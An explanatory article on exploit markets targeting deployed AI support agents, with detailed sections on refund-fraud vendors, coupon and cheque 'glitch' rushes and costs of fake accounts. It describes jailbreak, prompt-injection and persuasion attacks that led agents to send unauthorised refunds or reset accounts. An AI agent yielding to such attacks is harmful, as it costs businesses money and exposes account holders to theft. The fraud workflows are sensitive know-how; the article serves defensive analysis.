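# Online markets for exploits against deployed AI agents

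## What is an exploitation market?

An exploitation market is a network of people who find, trade and use methods for getting a business's systems to give away more than the business intended. They meet in forums, chat groups and private channels. They use these methods to get, for example, refunds on goods they keep, discounts meant for someone else, free use of a paid service, and other people's accounts. Much of this trade grew up around online shops with human customer-service staff, but it now also targets AI systems. In the spring of 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts after instructions for misusing Meta's AI support assistant spread on the messaging app Telegram, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported.

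An exploitation market trades exploits, which are repeatable methods for getting a system to give something its owner did not intend to give. A method can be resold only if it works for strangers, so one lucky refund has no resale value.

### What a deployed agent can do

A deployed agent is an AI system that serves the public for a business and, unlike a simple chatbot, which only produces answers, can take actions such as issuing refunds or changing account details. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three components: a model, instructions and tools. The model is a large language model, software that generates text one fragment at a time and, in an agent, also chooses the next step. The instructions are the guidelines that the business writes for the model, including its refund policy. The tools are software functions that the model uses to read or change records.

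*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a retailer whose agent has a written policy, 33 tools and a database. When a customer sends a message, the model reads it along with the policy and the conversation so far, then either replies or calls a tool, such as one that retrieves the order from the database. The tool's output is added to the text the model reads next. The model may then call another tool to send the refund, and the change to the database persists. The customer sees only the replies, not the policy or the tool calls, and so has to discover the agent's limits by asking.

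Businesses give their agents very different powers. Some agents can only answer questions, though they may still misstate a price. Others can grant discounts, refund purchases or alter accounts. Meta (2026) announced in March that its support assistant would answer questions, reset passwords and update profile settings. Meta's *Customer support* page also lists changing contact information and helping people regain access to their accounts. OpenAI advises builders to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it can change data, whether the action is reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. By these criteria, looking up an order is low risk. Sending a refund to a new gift card is riskier because the holder can spend the money within minutes.

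OpenAI also recommends agents for work that rigid rules handle badly, and gives refund approval as an example because it requires judgement and exceptions. When such a decision depends partly on a customer's story, the customer can get a better outcome by telling a more persuasive one.

### One exploit from discovery to patch

Sun, Oest and colleagues (2021), in *Having Your Cake and Eating It*, studied four underground forums where people traded in refund fraud, which means deceiving a retailer into refunding or replacing goods that the customer keeps. They divided the fraud into preparation, in which a client and a fraudster make a deal, followed by execution and monetization. An exploit's life starts before these stages, when someone discovers it, and ends after them, when the targeted business stops it.

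Take an imaginary shop that sells kitchen appliances and lets its agent grant $40 of store credit for a late parcel.

**Discovery.** A customer whose blender came a week late asks for the credit and gets it. She forgets, asks again the next day, and gets it again, because the credit tool doesn't check whether an order has already received one. She could report the weakness to the shop, which might pay her a reward called a bug bounty. Instead she asks ten more times and collects a total of twelve credits, worth $480.

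**Sharing or sale.** She then writes a short guide and sells it to fifty members of a private chat group for $20 each, making $1,000, more than twice what she took from the shop. Her buyers cannot inspect the method before paying, so they rely on vouches, which are public statements by earlier buyers that a seller delivered. A middleman may charge a fee to protect each side from being cheated by the other. The group's owner gains members.

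**Use.** The fifty buyers claim ten credits each, which costs the shop another $20,000. People who sell old customer accounts also profit, since a long, clean order history attracts less suspicion. In refund fraud, a client can even have a refund vendor handle the whole conversation for a share of the money. Then one of the fifty posts the guide in a public bargain-hunting group, for nothing but thanks, and claims jump to a thousand a day, costing the shop $40,000 daily.

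**Cash-out** turns store credit into money. The holder can buy appliances and resell them, or sell the credit itself below face value. Sun and colleagues quote a forum advertiser who wanted gift cards at 70 per cent of face value. At that rate, $40 of credit brings the seller $28 and leaves the exchanger a margin of up to $12. Resellers with good reputations on online marketplaces also earn money at this stage, as do agents who receive parcels at a third party's address. The final buyer of the goods gets a low price and may not know where they came from.

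**Patch.** A patch is a change that stops an exploit from working. How much the shop has lost by then depends on its detection threshold, D, the total loss at which it notices the exploit, and on its response delay, R, the time between noticing the exploit and stopping it. If money leaks at a steady rate r during the delay, then

total loss = D + r × R.

Suppose the shop's fraud staff notice when the claims reach $60,000, just under a day after the public post, and its engineers need two more days to repair the credit tool. The loss is $60,000 + ($40,000 × 2), or $140,000, and more than half of it comes after the staff notice. The shop could shorten the delay by switching the agent off at once, but every honest customer waiting for help would lose access to it too. Meta told Instagram users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026) that it had disabled the abused tool and fixed the bug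 behind it.

### Three weaknesses that look alike

The imaginary shop's agent broke no rule, and nobody had to persuade it to do anything. The fault was a missing check in a tool. When a customer gets money by chatting with an agent, outsiders see much the same thing whatever the cause, and news reports often describe every such case as somebody tricking a chatbot. The causes need separating because they require different repairs.

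Some exploits work on the model itself. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break the rules set by its developer or operator. Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction although it comes from someone with no authority to instruct it. For example, a customer may ask for a refund but has no authority to rewrite the refund policy. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to the way language models work. A database can keep commands separate from the data they act on, whereas a model receives its operator's rules and a stranger's message as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Training can teach a model to give the operator's words more weight, but on this view it cannot make the model keep the two strictly separate.

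An attacker can exploit an agent through persuasion alone. In tests by Hashemi Rad and colleagues, simulated customers told plausible stories and changed their approach when the agent resisted. One wanted a refund sent as a new gift card to an outside email address without the approval that the policy required. Across six models, these customers raised the failure rate by 17.53 per cent over four earlier attack methods. When the customer first completed an unrelated, legitimate request in the same conversation, the rate rose by a further 17.01 per cent. These figures do not translate directly into money, because the researchers also counted a failure when an agent resisted the forbidden request but then mishandled a legitimate one.

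Results also vary by industry. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) tested 100 scripts for getting unauthorised concessions from five models across ten kinds of customer service, and found airline support the easiest to exploit.

A customer can sometimes persuade an agent to break a rule in its instructions, but a business can keep the same model and enforce the rule in the surrounding code. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) tested a retail policy under which refunds may go only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the account. With the policy in their written instructions, agents built on leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, still sent money elsewhere when a customer insisted. When a separate program checked each refund's destination against the order record before allowing it, the agent refused and passed the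 case to a human. This evidence comes from a single scenario.

The opposite fault is a missing security check, and Meta attributed the Instagram thefts to one. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* quotes the company's explanation that the support tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in separate code let password-reset links go to email addresses that did not belong to the account. Before that explanation appeared, Krebs on Security quoted a threat researcher who compared the assistant to human staff, who are eager to help and can be tricked. If Meta's explanation is right, a routine comparison of two email addresses would have prevented the thefts, even if the model could still be persuaded.

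Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when an outsider gets it to use its broad permissions on the outsider's behalf. This flaw also occurs in agents that serve employees. In *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede spent a month attacking two workplace assistants and found that they acted with the broad permissions of their own service accounts, when they should have had only those of the person asking. David C relays a simple remedy from an online discussion, which is to reduce a model's permissions to those of the person whose text it is handling.

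Finally, the policy may lose money even when the model and the tools work perfectly. If a shop refunds missing parcels on the customer's word, an agent that applies the policy correctly will refund a customer who lies. Fraudsters in the forums that Sun and colleagues read preferred large merchants because such firms will risk a loss to keep customers happy. Tightening the policy can annoy customers. When the researchers asked shoppers about having to supply extra proof for a refund without a return, 24.6 per cent minded, some because they felt that the shop was questioning their character. A business may reasonably decide to accept some lying, so this is the only one of the three weaknesses that it might choose never to fix.

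### Motives and the edge of the law

Money is the obvious motive for using an exploit, but protest can be another. The Instagram hackers said the short account names they had seized would resell for more than half a million dollars. Hackers also used the same exploit to post pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House account, which brought them attention but no income.

Others want free service. Someone who gets a shop's support agent to write essays or code gets the work of a paid model while the shop pays for the computing. They don't need a refund or gift card to cash out, so even an agent with no control over money is worth exploiting. Some people also seek status, posting tutorials and answering beginners' questions on forums that display reputation scores and likes. A good reputation also earns sellers money by bringing in clients.

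A defence that works against one motive can fail against another. For example, a shop that makes its gift cards hard to resell will deter thieves but not a protester who wants a screenshot.

Much of what people do in bargain-hunting groups is lawful, such as using a published discount on its own terms or asking for a goodwill credit after a parcel arrives late. Promotion abuse is taking discounts, credits or sign-up rewards beyond what the business intended, for example by opening several accounts to collect a welcome bonus more than once. It usually breaks the terms of the offer, and whether it also breaks the law depends on the place and on how much deceit it involved. Lying to obtain a refund is fraud. The most serious cases involve groups that work with stolen accounts and forged documents. Of the 49,720 forum users whom Sun and colleagues linked to the refund trade, about a quarter were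 also active in discussions of stolen login details.

One exploit can attract people from across this range. The customer whose blender was late was entitled to her first $40, got the next $40 by an honest mistake, and took the rest knowing she wasn't owed it.

### Why older trades serve as evidence

Businesses have only recently let AI agents move money or change accounts, so the record of real attacks is short. Most of the evidence about how exploiters organise comes from three older practices, each of which resembles the exploitation of AI agents in a different way.

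Refund fraud has the target most like a deployed AI agent, a service desk that can grant money to someone with a convincing story. Forum posts about it go back to 2005, though the data stop in early 2019. The comparison is limited because the fraudsters were deceiving human employees. They preferred the telephone because it gave a representative less time to think, and they played one employee off against another who had not heard the earlier call. These tactics may not work on software.

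In promotion abuse, an automatic system makes the same mistake for everybody, and people share ways to exploit it. An agent that serves thousands of customers from one set of instructions is exposed in a similar way. But a model may respond differently to the same words on two occasions, so a published method for exploiting an agent may work less reliably for the people who copy it than a faulty discount code would.

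Jailbreak sharing involves the same technology as deployed agents, and anyone can copy a jailbreak's text for free. But most jailbreaks aim to make a model say something forbidden, and an agent that can be made to swear may still refuse to issue a refund. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) found that persuasion tailored to a company's policy worked better than well-known jailbreak prompts in simulated customer service. However, the attacking system had access to the policy, which a real customer would have to infer from the agent's replies.

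## How does the refund-fraud trade work?

In the simplest refund fraud, a customer acting alone receives a parcel and tells the shop that it never came. Many customers prefer to hire a refund vendor, who takes a share of the money. Other sellers supply the vendors with accounts, documents and training. Two studies describe this trade in detail. Sun and colleagues covered forum posts up to early 2019. *Return to sender*, published by Button, Cross and colleagues in May 2026, uses posts collected in late 2024 from two forums and 294 Telegram channels. Cifas, a British fraud-prevention organisation, funded the second study.

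### From order to fee

The client usually buys something in the ordinary way, then looks for a vendor on a forum. The vendor's advertisement links to a channel on a messaging app, either Telegram or Discord, where the two agree terms. These negotiations often stay private, but a few vendors publish a menu giving the fee, the largest order they will take, the number of items and the expected wait for each retailer. One menu that Sun and colleagues found covered 157 merchants in eight categories, including clothing, furniture and pet supplies. Vendors' limits vary widely. One took Walmart orders of up to $30,000, while another would handle only a single item worth $600 or less.

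The client then fills in a form about the order, delivery and payment, and says whether anyone has already asked for a refund. The client also gives the vendor the username and password for their shop account so that the vendor can pose as them. The account usually contains the client's home address, which becomes important if the two have a dispute.

Next the vendor contacts the retailer and tells a story. Button and colleagues list seven types of refund fraud:

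- claims that a parcel did not arrive
- claims that the box was empty or that items were missing
- claims that the goods were faulty or damaged
- faked tracking of a return
- the return of different goods
- false complaints about takeaway food
- "wardrobing", which means wearing clothes and then sending them back

A claim of non-delivery is the most common pretext in the forums that Sun and colleagues read.

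If the retailer asks for proof, a return or a card number as security, the vendor can buy help from people who each need to know only one small job. Some forge receipts and photographs. Others prepare sham return parcels, typically for $10 to $20, or supply prepaid card numbers. When the shop account is stolen, the vendor can also pay someone to bury the real owner's email alerts under junk messages.

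Some vendors say they have an insider at the retailer or courier who approves refunds or alters tracking records. In one channel that Button and colleagues studied, a vendor announced an insider at Walmart, set a 20 per cent fee and urged members to send in orders before the chance disappeared. Rivals often dismiss such announcements as advertising. Insiders do exist, but it is impossible to tell from the posts how many there are.

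The client pays the vendor when the refund arrives. The advertised wait ranges from nothing to six weeks. Sun and colleagues also found vendors who reversed this order. The client named a product and paid well below the shop price, and the vendor bought it with refunds from unrelated orders, so the client never had to make a claim.

Many attempts fail. Sun and colleagues read 1,000 threads about failures to find out why. Retailers had investigated expensive orders, noticed earlier claims on the same account, rejected forged documents or opened the returned box. Some fraudsters gave up when they had to appear in person, for example to sign for a parcel or return goods at a store. Vendors therefore set the order limits on their menus according to what they have learned about each retailer's checks.

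### How many people take part

Sun and colleagues measured the trade by starting with a leaked database from Nulled, a hacking forum, and following its links to other forums. They kept four forums that had enough discussion of retail scams, with about 559,000 threads in total. They drew 1,000 threads at random from each and labelled all 4,000 by hand as advertisements, requests to buy, discussion or unrelated. They used these to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, and ran it on the remaining threads. It scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 means no missed threads and no false alarms.

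About a tenth of the threads concerned refund fraud. The researchers found 2,251 vendors advertising it and extracted the names of 264 targeted merchants from the advertisements. These figures reflect offers rather than completed fraud, so a vendor who never obtained a refund counts the same as one with hundreds of clients. One person can also run several accounts. The trade's growth is harder to dismiss, because the number of newcomers joining it on two general forums kept rising even though overall registrations were flat or falling.

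Button and colleagues gathered 494,267 posts from 23,439 accounts, of which only 2,636 had posted ten times or more. They counted accounts separately on Telegram and the two forums, so a person who used all three could be counted three times. The count also misses clients who message a vendor privately and never leave a review. To include these silent participants, the researchers applied a multiplier from a 2024 study of hidden online communities and estimated a total of 60,000 to 90,000 people. The estimate depends on the assumption that refund groups have a similar proportion of silent members to the communities in that study.

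The study's account of who these people are rests on a smaller sample. For close reading, the researchers picked five threads or channels at random from each of the three platforms. Because they sampled whole conversations, which vary greatly in length, a single Telegram channel supplied 98 per cent of the posts in this sample. They then added a second large channel because its members often discussed Britain and insiders. Most of what the study reports about attitudes, jokes and worries therefore comes from the followers of two vendors, and mostly from users in the United States and Canada. The University of Portsmouth (2026) announced that most offenders were males aged 14 to 30, with an average age of 19, but the ages come from only 19 users who mentioned theirs. The counts of posts and accounts do not have this problem because they cover the whole collection.

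### How newcomers learn

Sun and colleagues traced 94 novices who had asked for help on the forums, reported at least one failure and later reported a success. Half of them posted about their first success within 46.7 days of joining, and 80 per cent within 293 days. These criteria exclude anyone who gave up, succeeded at the first attempt or didn't report their results, so the 46.7-day figure is a poor guide to a typical newcomer's chances. People may also post about a success some time after it happens.

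The researchers found 116 clients who first asked to buy a refund service and later advertised one, half of them within 67 days of their first purchase. One user asked for cheap, fraudulently obtained goods, then tried to hire a vendor, then looked for a forged image and advice on running their own scam. That user was advertising refunds to others 142 days after joining.

Beginners can pay for lessons. One seller in the study by Sun and colleagues charged €69 for a basic book, between €14.90 and €179.90 for most extras, including a €49.90 guide to starting a refund service, and €449.90 for personal mentoring. More recent prices come from Flare, a company that sells monitoring of criminal forums and so benefits when retailers worry about them. SC Media's *Refund fraud evolves into packaged digital products on underground markets* reports that Flare found guides on sale for $50 to $300 in 2026.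 Flare's own article, *Exploiting Major Retailers and Payment Platforms*, on the technology site Digitpatrox, says the sample was 3,686 posts, of which about 1,639 were unique. These are asking prices, and nobody outside the trade knows how many guides sell.

Much of the teaching is free. Button and colleagues describe a cycle that begins when a member asks a question, typically about one retailer, such as whether a claim of a certain size will succeed, whether a new account is good enough, or whether the same shop will pay twice. Others answer from experience and pass on news of changed procedures, and the group moves towards the retailers that look weakest. Members use the engineers' word "patched" for a weakness that a retailer has fixed. One user warned that Costco had one of the best fraud teams in retail. Another decided against claiming non-delivery after a courier photographed the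 parcel at the door.

When people share their failed refund claims, others can avoid repeating them. Sharing results would also help people who test a deployed agent, because a channel with a thousand members can compare a thousand conversations.

Vendors run many of these channels, even though they may lose a client each time a pupil succeeds. They can still earn money from amateurs by selling manuals and offering to rescue failed claims for a fee.

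### Vouches, unpaid fees and threats

A vendor works first and collects afterwards, so a client can keep the refund without paying the vendor. Vendors have written terms of service to discourage this. One vendor whom Button and colleagues quote raises the fee by 10 per cent if the client has not paid within 24 hours of the refund. After 36 hours, the vendor threatens to publish the client's personal details and to have the shop cancel the refund, charge the client again and file a police report.

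The client made all this possible by handing over a login and an address, and can hardly complain to the police. But a vendor who alerts the shop also draws its attention to a claim that the vendor made, so the threat to do so probably works best if the vendor never has to carry it out.

An incompetent vendor can get a client banned from a shop, and a dishonest one can steal the client's account or identity. Channel members complained about impostors who posed as well-known vendors and about "exit scams", in which a vendor stops answering and keeps clients' money. One user described people who paid scammers $1,000 for lessons they never received.

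Vouches are the main protection for clients. A typical one names the vendor, praises the speed of the service and gives the retailer or the amount. The examples that Button and colleagues print range from a $65 refund to a $5,000 claim still in progress. Vendors have an obvious reason to invent vouches, and Sun and colleagues found several vendors using the same screenshots as proof. People in the channels know this happens. When one user boasted of a large refund, others demanded a screenshot, and a member said he had offered a rival $500 to prove a single claim.

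Sun and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen vendors and found no significant difference in fees by reputation score, number of likes or length of time in business. Button and colleagues suggest that the lowest fees come from less competent vendors trying to attract clients, but they did not test this. A later section discusses the incentives behind trust between strangers in this illegal trade.

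### What each side earns

The 100 vendors in the older study charged roughly 15 to 30 per cent of the refund, with a minimum fee of $30 to $50. Button and colleagues found 28 vendors who published their fees and compared 14 who offered refunds from Amazon's British site. Those 14 charged between 13 and 30 per cent, with a median of about 22.5 per cent. Prices therefore barely changed between the two studies. Flare reports higher commissions of 30 to 50 per cent, but it searched for posts that mentioned methods or tutorials and may have picked up a different set of sellers.

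Users in Button and colleagues' sample claimed a median refund of $1,032. At the rates above, the two sides would split it as follows.

| Fee | Vendor receives | Client keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (lowest of the 14 vendors) | $134 | $898 |
| 22.5% (middle of the 14) | $232 | $800 |
| 30% (highest of the 14) | $310 | $722 |
| 50% (top of Flare's range) | $516 | $516 |

The client also keeps the goods. Someone who paid $1,032 for a laptop and got the money back has in effect bought it for the vendor's fee, a discount of 70 to 87 per cent at the 14 vendors' rates. A gift card refund is worth less. If the client sells the card at the forum price of 70 per cent of face value, they get $722, and keep $490 after paying a fee of 22.5 per cent of the full refund.

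Minimum fees make small claims unattractive. A $30 minimum with a 30 per cent rate applies to any refund below $100, and a $50 minimum with a 15 per cent rate applies to any refund below $333. Even the lower minimum would take half the refund on a $60 takeaway meal, so a customer who wants refunds on meals has good reason to learn the method. A guide costs $50 to $300, about as much as one vendor's fee on a median refund, so anyone planning several claims would save money by buying the guide, provided that the claims succeed.

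The vendor receives $232 from one successful claim if the client pays. Thirteen of these a month would bring in about $3,000, before the cost of forged documents and other help. Sun and colleagues saw part of a real vendor's turnover when they joined a Telegram group with 1,076 members. Between mid-November 2019 and the end of February 2020, members posted 227 screenshots of refunds. The 85 that showed an amount came to $81,159. The vendor charged 15 to 25 per cent, so these refunds alone would have earned between $12,000 and $20,000. The true figure could be much higher, because most screenshots showed no amount and many clients post nothing.

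To check whether the screenshots were genuine, the researchers showed some to two large American merchants, who confirmed several of the refunds, including one for $374.30 on an order that the customer had reported as undelivered. This shows that the vendor did obtain refunds, but not that every screenshot was genuine.

The $1,032 median has weaker support. It comes from 654 claims by fraudsters, and it mixes vouches for vendors with boasts by people who made their own refund claims. The researchers often had to guess the currency and assumed US dollars. People are also more likely to announce a $2,000 success than a $20 one. The largest entry, $200,000, records one user's remark that he knew people who had made that much in a month, rather than a single refund. Without it, the average claim drops from $2,419 to about $2,116, while the median hardly changes, so the median is the better guide.

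Two other figures are close to it. The 85 amounts in the older Telegram group average $955, and the median was $983.50 in the second channel that Button and colleagues read, where most claims came with a redacted receipt. All three figures depend on what people chose to post, but by all three, a typical advertised refund is worth about as much as a good phone or laptop.

A few vendors operate on a far larger scale. Amazon reports that Lithuanian authorities seized about €6 million in assets after arresting the operator of one refund group, and that an operator in Michigan caused retailers more than $4 million in losses. These amounts come from criminal cases, so they are stronger evidence than a vendor's advertising, though Amazon has an interest in making the problem look serious.

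### What retailers lose

Nobody can work out the national cost of the trade by adding up forum posts, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Most public estimates instead multiply the value of all returned goods by an assumed rate of fraud.

The best-known American figure for return fraud and abuse is $103 billion a year, from Appriss Retail's *2024 Consumer Returns in the Retail Industry* (2024). Appriss, which sells fraud-detection software to retailers, produced the report with the consultancy Deloitte. The figure is 15.14 per cent of the $685 billion in goods that Americans returned that year, and it covers returns to physical shops as well as online ones. The retail executives surveyed for the report named wardrobing, returns of shoplifted goods and collusion by employees among the common problems, and very little of that involves a refund vendor.

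The same report estimates that fraud and abuse in online claims, where a shopper reports a missing delivery or damaged goods, cost $21 billion. This smaller figure is closer to the vendors' business. In an earlier release, Appriss Retail gave a range of $21 billion to $35 billion, depending on the type of retailer, and judged 10.5 per cent of such claims fraudulent. These amounts include false claims that customers made without a vendor's help. They may also leave out vendors' sham returns, so they are not an upper limit on the trade.

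The National Retail Federation (NRF), the trade association for American retailers, uses a narrower definition of fraud that excludes wardrobing and ordering several sizes to keep one. Its *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025) estimates that 9 per cent of returns are fraudulent. That is $76.5 billion of a projected $849.9 billion in returns. *AI takes on return fraud as holiday returns surge* (Knutsson, 2025) gives the same figure for annual losses, citing Happy Returns, the returns company that worked with NRF on the study. The 9 per cent is an average of estimates by staff at large merchants who say they track such fraud, not a count of proven cases.

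Amateurs appear to commit much of the fraud. In the same study, 18 per cent of 2,006 shoppers who had recently returned an online purchase admitted to sending back an empty box in the past year, though that share is high enough to raise doubts about how carefully people answered. In an article for NRF (2026), Happy Returns attributes nearly one in five fraudulent orders in its own records to organised networks. If the same share applied to the $76.5 billion, these networks would account for about $15 billion, but this estimate is rough because it applies one company's count of orders to the value of returns nationwide.

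Britain has no comparable national measurement, so Button and colleagues extrapolated. They took £127 billion of online sales, assumed that customers return between 5 and 30 per cent of them, and assumed that between 5 and 15.14 per cent of those returns are fraudulent. Their estimates range from £317 million to £5.76 billion. The highest figure, which the university's announcement led with, is 18 times the lowest and depends on the American rate that Appriss Retail calculated for returns of every kind. The study's "median" of £2.3 billion comes from choosing middle values for both assumptions.

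Company records measure fraud more directly, though they cover a smaller part of the market. *Retailers lose £29 million to returns fraud across 1 million orders* (Retail Times, 2026) reports that ReBound Returns, which manages returns for retailers, examined one million returned orders and put the cost of fraud at £29 million, an average of £29 per returned order. *ReBound Returns' analysis reveals £29m losses from retail returns fraud* (Singsit, 2026) describes the same £29 million as "potentially fraudulent" returns over 11 months, which is a weaker claim than a confirmed loss.

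The value of a refund also differs from what the retailer loses. Suppose a shop refunds $1,032 for a laptop that it bought for $800. If the client would never have paid full price, the shop loses $800 plus the cost of delivery and of handling the claim. If the client would otherwise have bought the laptop honestly, the shop loses the full $1,032 plus the cost of handling the claim.

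## How does a promotion error become a mass loss?

People can exploit a pricing or coupon error without telling the retailer a story, and the instructions fit in one message, so participation can jump from a few people to thousands within hours. Growth in the refund trade is limited by labor, because a vendor has to tell the retailer a new story for every claim.

People abuse promotions mainly by rushing to use an error before the company fixes it, or by opening many accounts to collect the same welcome bonus repeatedly. The rush ends when the company corrects the error, but people can keep opening accounts for as long as the offer lasts.

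### Unlimited vouchers at Pinduoduo

Around midnight on Saturday 19 January 2019, users of the Chinese shopping app Pinduoduo found that they could claim unlimited 100-yuan vouchers (about $15 each). Some got them free and others paid 0.4 yuan. Caixin Global's *China’s Pinduoduo Reports Theft Worth Millions of Yuan* (2019) reports that the company said it had designed the voucher solely for a dating show and that criminals had obtained its QR code and spread it on social media. Pinduoduo didn't name the criminals or specify the loophole they had used.

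Many users spent the vouchers on phone credit and virtual coins, which arrive at once and are hard to take back. China Daily mentions one person who topped up a phone hundreds of times. *Golden Fleecers* (Tan, 2019) reports that others hoarded vouchers, and that some had several thousand by the time administrators noticed the error the next morning. Fu Liang, a technology analyst, told Caixin that so many orders in the middle of the night should have set off an alarm. He added that people could resell virtual coins within minutes, long before anyone at the company was likely to look.

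By noon on Sunday, Pinduoduo had cancelled every unspent voucher. Rumours put its loss at 20 billion yuan, or almost $3 billion. The company first said it had lost "tens of millions" of yuan, according to Sixth Tone's *E-Commerce App Loses ‘Tens of Millions’ From Coupon Glitches*, and then put its actual loss at less than 10 million yuan ($1.48 million). The company's first figure may include vouchers that people had claimed but not spent. Even a loss just under 10 million yuan would mean people spent nearly 100,000 vouchers at face value in one night, though it is unclear how many people spent them.

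Shanghai police set up a special group to investigate, and Pinduoduo promised to pursue the gang behind the theft until it was caught, according to Dou (2019), in *Chinese Police Begin Search for Cyber Thieves Who 'Stole' Millions From Pinduoduo*. But the company said it would not hold ordinary consumers responsible. It had limited its loss mainly by cancelling vouchers still in its own system.

### The "infinite money glitch" at Chase

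Chase, JPMorgan's American bank, normally lets customers withdraw only part of a cheque's value until the cheque clears. PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that a technical error in late August 2024 let them withdraw the full amount of a cheque deposited at a cash machine. Customers could deposit a worthless cheque and withdraw the money before the cheque bounced. Social media users called this the "infinite money glitch", though it is an old type of fraud known as cheque kiting.

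NBC DFW reported that the origin of the trend was unclear. Court records suggest that a few people were taking large sums before it became famous. Frank on Fraud's *The Aftermath* describes a Los Angeles customer who allegedly deposited two counterfeit cheques, totalling about $116,000, on 27 and 28 August. Claims Journal (2024) reported that a masked man paid a $335,000 cheque into a Houston customer's account on 29 August, and that the customer withdrew most of the money over two days. These people may have been ordinary cheque fraudsters who happened to benefit from the error. Their cases are also unusual, because Chase chose to sue over the largest amounts.

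On Friday 30 August, David Maimon, a criminologist who heads fraud research at the identity-checking company SentiLink, noticed a surge of bad deposits while monitoring Telegram. By Saturday the method had spread across social media, with videos of people queueing at cash machines in New York, and by Sunday it was in the news. Frank on Fraud's *The Viral Chase Bank Glitch Is Just Check Fraud* (2024), which pieced together this sequence, also found that one popular photograph of a crowd outside a branch was fake. Users soon reported that the bank had blocked their accounts. The bank estimated that thousands of people took part over a few days.

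NBC Washington reported that Chase had not disclosed its total losses when it filed its first lawsuits that October. The bank reviewed thousands of possible cases and sent more than 1,000 letters demanding repayment. By April 2025 it had sued nine customers, four in federal courts and five in state courts, where it could pursue sums below $75,000. In one state case, the bank says a Georgia customer still owes $57,847.69 after a $73,000 cheque bounced (NBC Miami, *JPMorgan Chase sues more customers who allegedly stole cash*).

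Rogelberg (2025), in *JPMorgan is going after even more customers who allegedly cashed in*, reported that Chase had won all four federal cases and "recouped" about $580,000 of the $660,000 it wanted. "Recouped" is probably too strong. When Frank on Fraud checked the court documents, none of the four defendants had answered the bank's claims. Chase had therefore won default judgments against three of them, and the fourth case was on hold because of a criminal investigation. The bank still has to collect the money it was awarded, and the blog's author doubted that it would collect any of it.

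Chase had one advantage over Pinduoduo because most of the people it pursued had used bank accounts in their own names, but it could not cancel cash that people had already withdrawn.

### How fast a crowd forms

The best evidence for growth within hours comes from Pinduoduo, where the whole rush happened in one night. The estimate of thousands at Chase covers several days, and there are no daily counts to show how many people joined on the Saturday.

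A lawful giveaway suggests how large such a crowd could become. On 6 February 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba began offering a 25 yuan ($3.60) coupon to anyone who downloaded its AI app, Qwen. Users placed five million orders in five hours and more than ten million in nine, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). Yicai Global's *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages* reported that users in several parts of China temporarily couldn't open the offer's page because of the demand. An unadvertised error would normally draw far fewer people, since Alibaba had advertised its offer and users had no reason to hesitate. Still, a business can't assume that a few dollars per person is too little to attract a crowd.

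The size of the crowd also depends on how long an error lasts. On 16 January 2025, from 2:40 to 2:45 pm, the payment service Alipay mistakenly took 20 per cent off every order, including credit card payments and visa fees (TechNode, *Alipay bugs allow users to get 20% discount on orders*, 2025). Five minutes is long enough for many customers to get a discount by accident, but leaves them little time to tell anyone else. Alipay said it would not ask for the money back.

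Frauds that take more preparation spread more slowly. In *Testimony of Dr. David Maimon*, Maimon (2026) told a committee of the US Congress how fraud against unemployment benefits grew on Telegram during the pandemic. His team found about 340 posts in one week of August 2020 and more than 12,000 in one week of October, a 35-fold increase that took two months. The posts were advertisements, tutorials and displays of successful applications, so they are a better measure of publicity than of theft.

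A crowd can also move on to a new target. Frank on Fraud reported that soon after Chase fixed its error, talk of a similar "glitch" at the investment company Fidelity spread through Telegram and Facebook. This time people were depositing bad cheques by phone, with deposit limits as high as $100,000.

### What an extra account costs

Taking a welcome bonus a hundred times requires a hundred accounts. Many services try to prevent this by texting a code to each new user's phone, assuming that few people own many phone numbers. Sellers get round the check by receiving the codes on numbers they control, and they charge a small fee for each code.

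*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduces an index of these fees, built by researchers at Cambridge. It uses prices that large sellers publish and covers more than 500 platforms, including shops, ride-hailing apps and fast-food chains, across 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that a phone verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain in the year to July 2025, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID.

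A new verified account is enough to claim a welcome bonus, but a service desk may not trust it because it has no history. Accounts with a history cost far more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,000 accounts for sale, about 30 per cent of which dated from before 2020. Many had large followings, which partly explains the higher prices.

| What the buyer gets | Price | Source |
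|---|---|---|
| Phone verification for Shopify, world average | $0.08 | University of Cambridge |
| Phone verification for Amazon, world average | $0.12 | University of Cambridge |
| Phone verification in the US, average across platforms | $0.26 | University of Cambridge |
| Phone verification in Japan, average across platforms | $4.93 | University of Cambridge |
| Existing Instagram account, median asking price | $298 | *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* |
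| Existing TikTok account, median asking price | $755 | *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* |

Verifications often fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent.

Suppose an American shop gives every new customer $10, and a bonus hunter wants to open a hundred accounts to collect $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the verifications would cost about $29 from a seller with a 90 per cent success rate and about $124 from one with a 21 per cent rate. At Japanese prices, even the more reliable seller's verifications would cost about $548, more than half of the bonuses. In either country, the profit would be lower than the bonuses minus the cost of verification, because the shop may also require a payment card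 or a delivery address, and somebody has to do the work.

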